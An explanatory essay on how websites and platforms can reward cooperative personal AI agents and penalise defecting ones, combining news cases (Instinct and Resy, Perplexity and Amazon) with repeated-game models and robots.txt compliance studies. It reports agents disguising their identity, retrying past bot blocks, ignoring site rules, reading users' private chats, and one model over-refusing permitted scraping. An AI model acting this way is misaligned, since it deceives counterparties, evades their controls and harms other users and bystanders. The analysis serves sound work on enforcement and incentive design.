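# How websites, marketplaces and other agents can reward cooperative AI agents and penalise defecting ones

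## Personal agents, the parties they deal with, and what counts as defection

A personal agent is an AI system that deals with websites and other parties on behalf of one person. It fills shopping carts, books tables and flights, cancels subscriptions and writes to customer service, where an earlier chatbot would have offered suggestions. The businesses and people it deals with can refuse it, charge it, demand proof of who sent it, or record its conduct and treat it accordingly the next time. If those responses are strong enough, an agent that keeps to reasonable rules will serve even a selfish user better than one that breaks them, and developers will have a commercial reason to build well-behaved agents even if no law requires it.

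In August or September 2026 (accounts differ), a venture investor asked an agent called Instinct to get him into 4 Charles Prime Rib, a Manhattan restaurant that takes bookings through the app Resy. The investor is the user, the person whose agent it is and whose interests it serves. The operator is the company that runs the agent and sends its requests, in this case a San Francisco startup named Spear Street Technology. Operators often, but not always, develop the underlying model themselves. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with, which here means Resy and, through it, the restaurant. It could also be a marketplace, a bank or somebody else's agent. According to *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*, a page from Fingerprint, which sells bot detection, the user sends a text message and Instinct does the job on a cloud computer with a real browser and the user's own stored passwords.

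On this errand, Instinct sent Resy about 200 requests an hour, according to ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, and also checked availability every 0.4 seconds during the hours when new tables opened. Resy shut the investor's account, and he found out only when he tried to book another dinner, with his parents. Resy later restored the account but made clear that it does not allow outside bots on its system.

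Errands like his are becoming common. Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק* reports that users make close to a billion dollars in purchases a year through Instinct, according to its founder, and that Muse, a rival from Meta, drew about 2.8 million installs in its first 12 days, according to the research firm Apptopia.

Defection is conduct that benefits an agent's user by breaking a counterparty's reasonable rules or shifting burdens onto others. An agent that books a table for five when two people are coming takes up three extra seats, but this is a mistake rather than defection because the user gains nothing. Defection also differs from disloyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses agents that harm their users by serving the company that deploys them instead, whereas a defecting agent can harm others by serving its user loyally. The same paper observes that computer science's standard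 model of an agent includes only the agent and its programmer or user, which leaves out the restaurant and the other diners.

### Three tables for one dinner

Suppose a user wants dinner for two on Friday at eight and has not decided where. A cooperative agent books one table, while an agent built to serve only its user books tables at three restaurants and cancels two on Friday afternoon, once she has decided. The extra bookings give her more time to choose and some backups, and she probably pays nothing for them if the agent cancels in time.

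Suppose sixty parties are looking for dinner in a neighbourhood with sixty free tables. Every party gets to eat if each agent holds one table, but if every agent tries to hold three, the fastest twenty take all sixty and the other forty parties find nothing. Those twenty agents release their forty spare tables on Friday afternoon, but by then some of the parties without a table have made other plans, so some tables stay empty. Before knowing whose agent will be fastest, all sixty users would prefer that each agent hold only one table.

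But no single user gains by telling her agent to stop holding extra tables. Holding three gives her a choice even if the others hold one each, and the spare tables are worth more to her if the others also hold three, because there will be no free tables to switch to.

This is a social dilemma, in which each party does best by an act that leaves the group worse off when everyone does it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that competent AI assistants acting rationally for the people they represent can produce poor results for everyone together. A social dilemma differs from a coordination problem, which *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) defines as a case where the members of a group want the same thing and fail only to fit their plans together. Announcing a convention can be enough to solve a coordination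 problem, since nobody gains by departing from it. Here, every agent has a reason to break a rule such as "one table per party", so announcing it would achieve little unless something also changed what the user gains by breaking it.

The failure in this story can happen even when the agent is well made. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) traces such failures to effects that no single system's objective accounts for, and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that examining agents individually is not a reliable way to infer how a population of them will behave. A developer could therefore release a booking agent that performed very well in thorough testing but still empties the reservation book.

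People hoarded restaurant tables long before they had agents to do it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Reservation scalpers are headed for Philly. Can restaurants clap back?* (2026) recounts the case of a Brown University student who told the New Yorker in 2024 that he had made $70,000 by booking under fake phone numbers and aliases and reselling the reservations. An agent reduces the work of holding two spare tables from an evening of clicking to a text message.

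It is hard to establish how much of this already happens. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) describes watching a month of tables at a San Francisco restaurant disappear in about 90 seconds. He suspected software but could not show it. He also reports that Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of New York's Golden Steer, says AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled, though this is her impression rather than a count. *Por que uma mesa em restaurantes virou uma disputa bilionária nos EUA* (Exame, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports an estimate by the chef of Gramercy Tavern that New York restaurants lose 10 to 15 per cent of bookings every night to cancellations and no-shows of all kinds. The same article puts the average profit of full-service restaurants at 2.8 per cent of sales, so a few more empty tables would hurt their profits.

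Booking platforms have known about overlapping reservations for years. OpenTable's *No-shows*, a page addressed to restaurants, explains that a diner cannot make a second booking within two hours either side of the first. This rule doesn't cover tables held on Resy or by telephone, so an agent with the user's passwords for several services can hold a table on each.

### Who bears the cost

An agent can defect against the counterparty itself, most plainly by breaking its access rules. eBay's user agreement, for instance, bars agents that buy on a user's behalf unless the company has given permission. An agent can also defect by hiding what it is, which takes away the counterparty's chance to decide whether to deal with it, even if the agent then behaves well. According to Fingerprint, Instinct does not sign its traffic, logs in as its user would, and asks the user for any security code the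 site sends so that it can type it in. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) identifies this kind of concealment as the core of Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser presents itself to Amazon as ordinary Chrome. The user of such an agent is not necessarily dishonest. Fingerprint's software labels Instinct "bad", but the company explains that the label refers to the undeclared identity and that most of the users are real customers running errands.

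Plain deceit also counts as defection. Barmann quotes a Manhattan restaurateur who told Grub Street that he receives AI-written emails asking to move a booking for six because someone is dying.

Hoarded bookings mainly harm other users. The restaurant may lose little if the cancelled tables fill up again, but diners who searched earlier and found nothing have missed out. Restaurants do have some reason to care. Rob Mosher, who co-owns a restaurant in Chicago, complained to the National Restaurant Association (2025) that guests see no availability online and assume they are shut out. But a restaurant wants to fill its tables, which is not quite the same as giving the public a fair chance at them, so an owner could rationally tolerate a hoarder who always cancels early enough.

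An agent can also harm people outside the deal. Reuters found that Muse had been getting into users' encrypted chats on the messaging service Signal without their knowledge, according to The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов*. Reading private messages may well help an agent run errands, but it exposes the people who wrote them without their consent. *AI Agents and the Law* raises the graver possibility that users could run disinformation campaigns through their agents. A shop that sells shoes to such an agent loses nothing from any of this and usually won't know about it, so it has little reason to act.

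A single act can affect more than one party. When Instinct checked for tables every 0.4 seconds, it added load to Resy's servers and put its user ahead of everyone refreshing the page by hand.

### When the rule itself is in dispute

The word "reasonable" matters in defining defection as breaking a site's reasonable rules, because a site can write rules to protect its revenue at its customers' expense as well as rules to protect those customers.

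Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether a shopping agent needs the website's consent as well as the shopper's. Amazon says it repeatedly asked Perplexity to stop sending shopping agents, and that companies buying for customers should operate openly and respect a service's decision on whether to take part. Perplexity replies that shoppers have a right to an assistant and that Amazon fears fewer people will see its advertisements. VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026) reports both positions. Meta makes a similar argument for Muse, saying that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* points out that a user's permission to act does not mean the website has agreed to deal with the agent. It also notes that Amazon's own Buy for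 Me feature can purchase products from other brands' websites. The courts have not settled the dispute. An appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in August 2026, and Amazon has since filed an amended complaint.

Srinivasan calls what platforms stand to lose "experiential control", the power to shape what customers see on the way to a purchase. Some of their rules plainly defend that power, but others don't. For example, JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that move money using shared passwords where it can, and a customer seems unlikely to object to that on reflection. Resy's rule is somewhere in between, because it bars third-party agents on grounds of security and load but allows bookings through ChatGPT and Claude, according to Inc. Russia.

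One way to sort these rules is to ask whether a site's own customers would want the rule if it applied to all of them. A limit of one table per party passes this test, and so does a cap on requests per second. A rule that mainly keeps shoppers looking at advertisements probably fails, although the advertising may also pay for things that shoppers like. It is not clear that an agent that breaks such a rule is defecting, or that a site that punishes the agent is encouraging cooperation.

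### Two routes to cooperation

Legislatures could require developers to build cooperative agents, such as ones that disclose that they are AI or never hold more bookings than their user needs. Such a law would cover harms to outsiders as well as to the businesses an agent deals with. Existing restaurant laws are much narrower. Philadelphia's, signed in January 2026, fines third-party websites $1,000 per violation for selling reservations without the restaurant's consent. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that it does not cover private deals in a Facebook group. By the same reasoning, it would not cover a user whose agent holds three tables and sells none. New York passed a law on booking services in 2024, and Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, asks whether the new AI apps comply with it. Lawmakers also have to keep up with the technology.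 *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* points out that AI systems can change in days where an organisation might need months.

The other route is counterparty enforcement, in which those an agent deals with refuse it, limit it, charge it or record its bad behaviour. This doesn't require general agreement on how agents should behave, since a restaurant already knows what a bad booking looks like. Counterparties can also reward good behaviour. OpenTable takes bookings through integrations with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and others, and in a product announcement OpenTable (2026) claims that these brought in 17 times as many seated diners as the year before. A reliable approved channel is useful to users, and a platform can close it to agents that misbehave.

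To penalise a defection, a counterparty has to notice it, attribute it to someone, remember it, perhaps tell others, and impose a loss that the user feels. A case without AI shows the whole sequence. In January 2026 several people messaged the owners of Mawn, a 28-seat restaurant in Philadelphia, to say that a woman was offering its reservations for sale in a Facebook group. The owners cancelled all 11 of her bookings, posted a screenshot on Instagram that showed her name, and said they would like to ban her from booking again. The penalty worked because customers noticed the offer and the seller had used her own name.

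Agents make several of these steps harder. Resy could easily notice hundreds of requests an hour, but three bookings on three services are harder to notice because each restaurant sees only one ordinary customer who cancelled.

Attribution was easy when Instinct logged in to the investor's own account. It was much harder when *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct* (Kawale, 2026) tested the agent on the Indian Railways booking site, where short-notice tickets go on sale at ten in the morning and sell fast. The site blocks roughly 46 per cent of its incoming traffic as suspected bots. It turned the agent away 30 times across 22 browser sessions, and the agent could not prove that it was buying one seat for one real passenger. If the railway had no objection to agents as such, this was a false refusal, because the site blocked an agent that was cooperating. The refusals also didn't stop the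 agent, which kept opening new browsers and had the ticket 21 minutes after sales began.

What a counterparty remembers about an agent depends on what it chooses to record. OpenTable records a no-show, emails the user, lets the user dispute it, and suspends the account after four in 12 months. But its terms count a no-show only when the diner fails to cancel at least 30 minutes ahead, so an agent that cancels its two spare tables at seven o'clock for an eight o'clock dinner keeps a clean record. Dave Strauss, a London restaurateur, had no record to rely on when a bot rang to book a table. He told it never to call again, according to The Insider, citing The Guardian.

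Shared records let restaurants learn how a guest behaved elsewhere. Resy is building systems to identify profiles that other restaurants have flagged, according to its *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud*. Sharing makes the consequences of a bad record more serious, even when the record is mistaken.

The loss has to reach the user, and blocking a browser session doesn't achieve that if the agent can open another. A booking fee can, if the restaurant keeps it when a diner cancels. One restaurateur in Resy's article charges $2.50 per person, so if other restaurants did the same, a couple with one table would pay $5 and a couple with three would pay $15. How large the loss must be depends on how often counterparties catch the conduct, but it has to affect something the user values. The investor could not use his Resy account to book anywhere until Resy restored it,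 and he ran into the block while arranging a meal with his parents that had nothing to do with the steakhouse. Resy locked him out rather than Spear Street, whose software had set the pace of the requests. Such penalties put pressure on an operator only if its users work out why they are losing accounts, and then ask for a better-behaved agent or switch to one.

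## When a penalty makes cooperation the user's best choice

Whether a penalty deters a selfish user depends on how much she gains from defection, how often counterparties catch it, and how much she will need them afterwards. Economists combine these quantities using the theory of repeated games, which studies people who deal with one another repeatedly and can respond to past behaviour. The simplest case has one user and one booking platform.

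Suppose the user books a table through the platform once every period. Being able to book there is worth v to her each time. Her agent can cooperate by holding one table, or defect by holding a few spares, which adds g to what she gets that period. The platform catches a defecting agent with probability p each period and then closes her account permanently. A dollar next period is worth d dollars to her today, where d is between zero and one. A low d may mean that she is impatient, or that she probably won't need the platform again. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this theory, notes that d can stand for the probability that the dealings continue for another period.

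### The basic condition

The user picks a setting for her agent and leaves it, so she has two totals to compare. Let C be the value today of always cooperating. She gets v now, and next period she faces the same prospect again, discounted by d:

C = v + d·C, so C = v/(1−d)

Let D be the value of always defecting. She gets v + g now. With probability 1−p she still has her account next period and carries on, and with probability p she gets nothing more:

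D = v + g + d·(1−p)·D, so D = (v+g)/(1−d+d·p)

Cooperation is at least as good when C is no smaller than D. Multiplying out gives v·(1−d+d·p) ≥ (v+g)·(1−d). The term v·(1−d) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

g ≤ d·p·v/(1−d)

The right-hand side is the chance of losing the account multiplied by what the account is worth from the next period on. The same limit therefore applies to an agent that usually cooperates and is considering a single defection.

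In the booking case, suppose access is worth $10 a period, d is 0.9, and the platform catches a defecting agent one time in five. Future access is then worth $90 to the user today, and a one-in-five chance of losing it costs her $18 on average. If the spare tables are worth less than $18 to her, she does better with an agent that holds only one table.

Wolitzky gives the textbook form of this condition, which assumes that everyone sees every defection. Cooperation is then the user's best choice as long as the gain from defecting is no more than d/(1−d) times the loss per period, which is $90 here. If a platform catches only one defection in five, the deterrent is a fifth as large, unless the platform can increase the loss.

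The limit depends heavily on how long the user expects to stay. At d = 0.5 it falls from $18 to $2, and for a tourist who will never book in the city again it is zero. Exclusion therefore works best on regular customers. It also works less well when it is temporary. If the platform suspends a caught user for three periods, she loses $10 in each, worth about $24 today, and the limit is about $4.90. Resy restored the investor's account after locking him out over Instinct's requests, so the limit in his case was closer to the one for a suspension.

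The gain also varies between errands. An agent might hold only one table on ordinary Fridays because the spares are worth $5, but hold three on New Year's Eve, when the spares are worth $40.

### A rival that does not enforce

A banned user rarely loses everything, because she can book elsewhere. Suppose a rival platform that never bans anyone is worth w = $8 a period to her. Exclusion now costs her only the difference between the two platforms, so v−w takes the place of v:

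g ≤ d·p·(v−w)/(1−d)

With the same numbers, the limit falls from $18 to $3.60. The first platform still catches as many defections and bans users for life, but most of the penalty is gone because the user can switch to another platform.

The $8 has to include anything she could gain by defecting on the rival platform. If it covers only an honest booking there but her agent could also hoard there, a banned user gets 8 + g each period, and the limit drops to about $1.30. If hoarding is worth more than $2 to her, she does better hoarding on the rival than cooperating on the first platform, so even certain detection would not deter her.

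In a labour-market model by Shapiro and Stiglitz, which Wolitzky reviews, an employer can dismiss a worker who shirks, but dismissal doesn't deter shirking if the worker can find an equally good job the next day. Employers therefore pay more than the worker could expect elsewhere, to make the job worth keeping. A booking platform can similarly give well-behaved agents a service they can't get from its rivals, such as faster confirmation or tables that restaurants release nowhere else. Each extra dollar of value per period raises the limit by $1.80 in this example.

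### Cooperators refused by mistake

Platforms also ban the wrong people. Let q be the probability that the platform excludes a cooperating agent in a given period, again for good. The value of defecting stays the same, with p now covering every reason for which a defector might lose the account. The value of cooperating falls:

C = v + d·(1−q)·C, so C = v/(1−d+d·q)

Comparing this with D as before gives

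g ≤ v·d·(p−q)/(1−d+d·q)

If q is 0.05, the limit is about $9.30, so mistaken exclusions remove nearly half of the incentive to cooperate. This is partly because cooperation lowers the user's chance of exclusion from 20 per cent only to 5 per cent. The account is also worth less because she may lose it even if her agent cooperates. Its total value to a cooperating user falls from $100 to about $69.

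A stricter filter can therefore weaken the incentive to cooperate. Suppose the stricter rules catch 30 per cent of defectors and wrongly exclude 15 per cent of cooperators. The gap is still 15 points, but the limit falls to about $5.70 because good standing does not last as long. If the two rates are equal, as on a platform that blocks every agent it recognises, the limit is zero. Such a platform may receive fewer agents, but users whose agents get through have no reason to prefer well-behaved ones.

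An appeals process helps if it returns accounts to cooperators more often than to defectors. The error rates used here are only illustrative, and those of real detection systems would have to be measured.

If both complications occur together, v−w replaces v in the last formula. The table gives the limit in each case and the share of defections a platform would have to catch to deter a defection that gains $5.

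| Case | Largest gain that exclusion deters when p = 0.2 | Catch rate needed to deter a $5 gain |
|---|---|---|
| One platform, no mistakes | $18.00 | 6% |
| Rival platform worth $8 | $3.60 | 28% |
| False refusals at 5% | $9.31 | 13% |
| Rival and false refusals | $1.86 | 45% |

All of this assumes that a banned user cannot come back under another name. If they could, the penalty would be no more than the money and effort needed to open a new account.

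### Enforcement by strangers

The rival weakens the penalty only because it doesn't act on the first platform's bans. If it refused the same users, w would fall to zero and the limit would return to $18. Sharing bans can raise the limit further when a user depends on several platforms. Suppose three platforms, each worth $10 a period to her, honour one another's bans, and her agent deals with them on different days. A defection against one now risks $30 a period, which raises the limit to $54. But Wolitzky explains, following Bernheim and Whinston, that pooling identical dealings adds nothing if an agent can defect everywhere at once and everyone sees it, because its gain then grows in proportion to the penalty.

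This kind of sharing requires a business to punish conduct that did it no harm. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992), the classic analysis, models a community whose members play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person social dilemma, with changing partners.

One of Kandori's results assumes that members know only what happened in their own encounters and cannot recognise past partners. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, describes the strategy that sustains cooperation in these conditions. Everyone cooperates until a partner defects on them, and from then on defects against everybody. Defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until it comes back to the person who started it, so someone patient enough would rather not defect first. According to Wolitzky, the spread is exponential at first, so even a large community reacts fairly quickly.

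Victims may not want to retaliate. Someone who has just met the only defector in a community may prefer to keep cooperating, because retaliating would speed up the collapse of a community that still treats her well. Kandori's solution requires that being exploited hurt so much that she won't risk it again, and Pei notes that the required harm becomes implausibly large as the community grows. A single defection also ends cooperation for everyone. Ellison later fixed much of this by letting the community return to cooperation from time to time, for instance whenever a public random signal takes a certain value. Cooperation then survives mistakes as long as they are rare.

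Kandori's strategy does not sustain cooperation when some members never cooperate. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that a small share of such members makes cooperation impossible in a large anonymous group. Wolitzky's survey explains that in a large group, one more defector hardly changes how often anybody meets defection, so a selfish member can also defect and face much the same treatment as before. This makes it hard for agents and businesses to keep one another honest through experience alone, since somebody will surely release an agent that always defects. A restaurant that refuses all agents after one bad booking is following something close to Kandori's strategy, and it turns away agents that had nothing to do with that booking.

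Letting members recognise one another helps less than one might expect. If any two members seldom meet, each encounter shows only how one person behaved on one occasion, and learning about everybody takes too long. Wolitzky reports that cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions if members can tell each other what they think of third parties. Sugaya and Wolitzky also mention splitting into smaller groups, though this loses some of the gains from dealing with outsiders.

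Kandori's other main result assumes that each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and that the community revises the labels in a systematic way. Members can then rely on a partner's label instead of knowing them personally, and the community can achieve any outcome that benefits all its members. This result needs a much stronger assumption about information, because somebody has to update each label correctly and everybody has to be able to see it.

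A label can also contain too little information. If a record lists only what a member did, and not to whom, a member who defected to punish a cheat looks the same as one who cheated an honest partner. Wolitzky shows that cooperation can fail for this reason. This is much less of a problem when members punish by refusing to deal, because nobody benefits from turning away a partner they expect to cooperate. Websites usually punish in this way. A restaurant, for example, gains nothing by refusing a reliable guest, so a record of its refusals needs less context than a record of retaliatory cheating would.

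### The merchants' judges

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, ask who would keep such labels and why anyone would consult them. They study the Champagne fairs of medieval Europe, where merchants from distant places often promised to deliver goods or pay later. A merchant could cheat and then go home, where no state could punish him.

They first suppose that every trader knows whether his next partner broke the rules in his last trade. Merchants can then punish a partner who cheated someone else, and honest trade can last even if no two merchants ever meet twice. They then suppose that nobody knows anything about a new partner and no one's conduct can affect how later partners treat him, in which case everyone cheats at every opportunity.

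A judge can fill the gap without telling everyone everything. In the model, trade proceeds in these steps:

1. Before trading, each merchant may pay a fee to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant who paid for the inquiry and was cheated may pay to bring a complaint.
4. The judge, who in the basic model is honest and never mistaken, awards damages if the complaint is valid.
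5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him, but the judge records a refusal.

Merchants won't trade honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or who skipped the inquiry. A cheat who refuses to pay therefore loses all his future honest trade, so it is worthwhile for him to pay. That makes it worthwhile for his victim to complain, and the prospect of a complaint makes cheating unprofitable. Checking a stranger's record benefits the whole community, but the merchant who checks bears the expense. The judge hears complaints only from merchants who made the inquiry, which gives every merchant a selfish reason to make it.

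This works under a condition similar to the booking platform's. If an honest trade earns 1 and an inquiry costs Q, the extra gain from cheating can be at most (1−Q)·d/(1−d). Here v is the profit from a trade after the inquiry fee, and p is 1 because the judge makes no mistakes. Victims must also be able to afford to complain. In an example from Milgrom and colleagues, honest trade is sustainable at d = 0.9 even though cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, an inquiry costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any compensation is lost before it reaches the victim.

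An online platform could copy the inquiry rule by accepting reports only from restaurants that check incoming guests against the shared record. The judge's accuracy would be harder to copy, because it is much easier to establish that one guest held three tables than that she never meant to use two of them.

The judge may also be corrupt and threaten to record a false unpaid judgment against an honest merchant unless the merchant pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants can rationally refuse if each expects that paying once will lead to further demands. The judge then gets neither the bribe nor his fee. Milgrom and colleagues find that bribes are harder to prevent when a merchant has cheated and wants to hide it, because both the merchant and the judge gain. Such a bribe harms the next merchant who trusts the clean record.

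Rival markets were a problem for the medieval fairs too. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that smaller fairs struggled to compete with Champagne because a merchant could cheat at one of them and return to Champagne without losing his rights there. They admit that their model does not explain how news of a merchant's dishonesty travelled between trading centres.

Historians have challenged the example. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, conclude that public institutions, rather than private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs controlled who came and went and jailed merchants caught cheating, which goes well beyond keeping a record. The mathematics doesn't depend on the history, but the fairs are poor evidence that records and refusals to trade were once enough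 to enforce contracts without public authority.

### Why these results show only what is possible

Kandori, and Milgrom and colleagues, prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone, but they do not prove that people will reach it. Repeated games usually have many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient and see everything the others do, almost any outcome can be stable as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them.

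Mutual defection is one of the stable outcomes. If every merchant expects all the others to cheat and ignore the judge, paying for an inquiry is a waste of money, leaving a judgment unpaid has no consequences, and each merchant does best by cheating. Agents and websites could settle into the same pattern. If sites assume that every agent hoards and block them all, a user loses nothing by choosing one that hoards, and the sites' assumption comes true.

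More recent work on AI has the same limitation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider four ways of supporting cooperation, including repeated dealings and reputation. They show that each can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original one-off game. This result concerns what rational agents could do, so experiments are needed to find out how language models actually respond.

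Bad rules can also be stable, because the basic condition includes the user's gain from breaking a rule but not the harm that breaking it does to others. Suppose a marketplace forbids agents to compare its prices with those of other shops, and comparing them would save the user $12 a period. With the numbers above, she obeys because $12 is less than $18, and she would obey a ban on hoarding for the same reason. Members of a group can also hold one another to bad rules. In the model of Milgrom and colleagues, a merchant who fails to join a boycott is boycotted himself. The threat that sustains a boycott of cheats could equally sustain one of honest newcomers.

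Small groups may settle on a good equilibrium by talking. Wolitzky mentions that large groups face what Bowles and Gintis call the "missing choreographer" problem, because the theory assumes that everyone has somehow agreed on which pattern to follow. A dominant platform can partly act as the choreographer. If it publishes its rules and bans violators automatically, the user faces a fixed policy and only has to work out which choice is best for her. But the platform chooses the rules, and they may not suit its customers.

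### The user's calculation and the operator's

A user makes the choice this condition describes when she picks one agent over another or switches on a setting such as "hold backup tables", so the quantities that matter are the ones she perceives. For the investor who used Instinct, p was effectively close to zero until Resy shut his account, because he didn't know his agent was doing anything a platform might punish.

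Operators decide whether an agent cooperates or defects by default, and their incentives differ from their users'. An operator gains from a defection only to the extent that defecting helps it win or keep customers. When a platform closes one user's account, the operator loses at most that user's business. Defection could therefore be the better default for the operator even where it leaves most of its users worse off.

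The result changes if the platform can penalise the operator as a whole. Suppose an operator has 10,000 users whose agents each hoard tables once a period, and the platform has a one in a thousand chance of catching each one. An individual user has little to fear, since her limit is nine cents. But the platform will catch about ten agents each period, so it will almost certainly detect the operator. If it then blocks all the operator's agents, the operator loses access for all its customers. The operator probably also expects to stay in business longer than any one user expects to need a table, so its d is higher.

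A collective penalty is weaker if users decide how their agents behave. One hoarder among 10,000 barely affects the chance that the platform blocks everyone, so each user may as well hoard and hope the others don't. Wolitzky shows that, for this reason, group penalties weaken very quickly as groups grow. The operator would have to police its own customers, for example by removing the backup-table setting or closing the accounts of users who find a way to hoard without it.

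Developers can instruct or train a model to be considerate, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that this relies on well-meaning users or model providers. If counterparties make defection leave whoever controls the agent's settings worse off than cooperation would, that person has a reason to choose cooperation even if they are not well-meaning.

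## Detecting agents and refusing them

A penalty gives users a reason to prefer cooperative agents only if it hits defecting agents more often than cooperating ones. Websites mostly try to catch bad automation with tools they already had for search crawlers, scrapers and fraudsters. Those tools tell software from people, but a booking platform needs to tell an agent that holds one table from an agent that holds three. This mismatch explains much of what went wrong in the autumn of 2026, when large companies began turning personal agents away.

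### robots.txt

The oldest of these tools is robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site. The site owner uses it to list automated visitors by name and the pages each may fetch, and can also ask for a delay between requests. The server doesn't enforce any of this, so the arrangement depends on honour, as *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains. A visiting program may or may not read the file, and its operator decides whether to comply.

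A site owner can also list the wrong crawler names. 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024) reported that hundreds of sites had blocked Anthropic's old crawlers but not its new one. Anthropic then set the new crawler to obey the old entries, though no site could have forced it to. Even a correct list covers only who may fetch which pages and how fast, so a site can't use it to tell a considerate booking from one made by a hoarder.

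Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to software acting at a person's request. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) compare their positions in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User fetches pages that ChatGPT users ask about, and OpenAI states that because users initiate these fetches, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Anthropic commits to obeying robots.txt and makes no exception for fetches that a user requested. xAI does not state a position in its documentation.

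Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots obey robots.txt by replacing the file every two weeks on a busy site at their university. After a permissive baseline, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, then asked most bots to stay within one section of the site, then asked most bots to stay out altogether. They used the server logs to calculate the share of each bot's requests that followed each rule.

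| Type of visitor | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average of all nine types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

The delay column overstates obedience, because many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before anyone asked them to. The perfect score for AI assistants appears to come from a single bot, ChatGPT-User, whose results match those of the whole category. That bot followed the rule only 13 per cent of the time when one section stayed open, so its 100 per cent score doesn't show that it followed rules in general. Headless browsers, which software runs without a screen, ignored the ban almost completely. Most of those in the study were probably scrapers, but like silent agents, they rarely gave a recognisable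 name.

On their own test sites, Liu and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-User and the main crawlers of Amazon, Apple and Anthropic obeyed the file, while ByteDance's Bytespider did not.

By the autumn of 2026 ChatGPT-User was behaving differently. Between September and November, Chen and colleagues asked AI services questions about pages on two sites they controlled and logged the requests. ChatGPT-User never fetched robots.txt. Anthropic's Claude-User had read it within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. xAI's fetcher identified itself as an ordinary Mac browser, sent a median of six requests per question, and made no request for robots.txt that the researchers could trace to it. Both sites allowed every crawler, so the experiment shows only which programs read the rules, not which break them, but a program that never reads the file can't deliberately obey it. Meanwhile,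 without giving site owners a say, OpenAI had gone from promising that ChatGPT-User would respect robots.txt to stating that the rules might not apply.

TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licensing and so profits when publishers worry about bots, has published figures from its customers' sites. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 bypassed robots.txt, about four times the earlier share. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land reports that TollBit found roughly 15 per cent of identified page-fetching agents in Europe reached pages that robots.txt had closed to them. *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* (Fernandez, 2026) adds that some agents did this on about half the sites that named them and others on fewer than 15 per cent. The 2025 figure counts requests and the 2026 figure counts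 agents, so they don't show a trend.

Compliance can also depend on the model, if the operator leaves it to read a site's rules and decide what to do. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) gave six models from early 2026 a tool for fetching pages and told them to scrape the home pages of 1,626 popular sites that prohibit scraping. Given only that instruction, five of the models almost never complied with the sites' rules, and Grok complied 11 per cent of the time. When the instruction included each site's rules, GPT, Claude and Gemini complied more than 70 per cent of the time. A warning about breach of contract and computer-misuse law raised Claude's compliance to 85.9 per cent.

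A user who wants the page has no reason to write such a warning, and may write the opposite. When told to ignore the rules, GPT still complied with them 11.7 per cent of the time and Grok 0.6 per cent. Claude refused on 99.7 per cent of the sites, but it also refused on 98.5 per cent of another 269 sites that don't prohibit scraping, so it was probably reacting to the wording of the request. The test is strict in counting a single fetch of a home page as a violation. In 1,024 of the 1,626 cases, the prohibition appears only in the terms of service. The 180 people in a human comparison complied about as rarely as the models. An operator could insert each site's rules automatically, but that would make its own product less useful.

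### Names and addresses

A site that wants to enforce its rules has to check visitors itself. The simplest check uses the User-Agent header, a line of text that identifies the visiting program. The server compares the name with a list and either sends the page or returns an error. Sites now routinely refuse crawlers. According to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses data from the network company Cloudflare, sites answered 23.8 per cent of crawler requests in September with a 403, the code for a deliberate refusal.

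A program can give any name, so careful sites also check that the request comes from a network address the operator has published. Akamai, which sells bot detection, recommends checking at least two such factors. Kim and colleagues traced some apparent violations by well-behaved bots to impostors using their names, so a site that checked only the name would have blamed the wrong operator.

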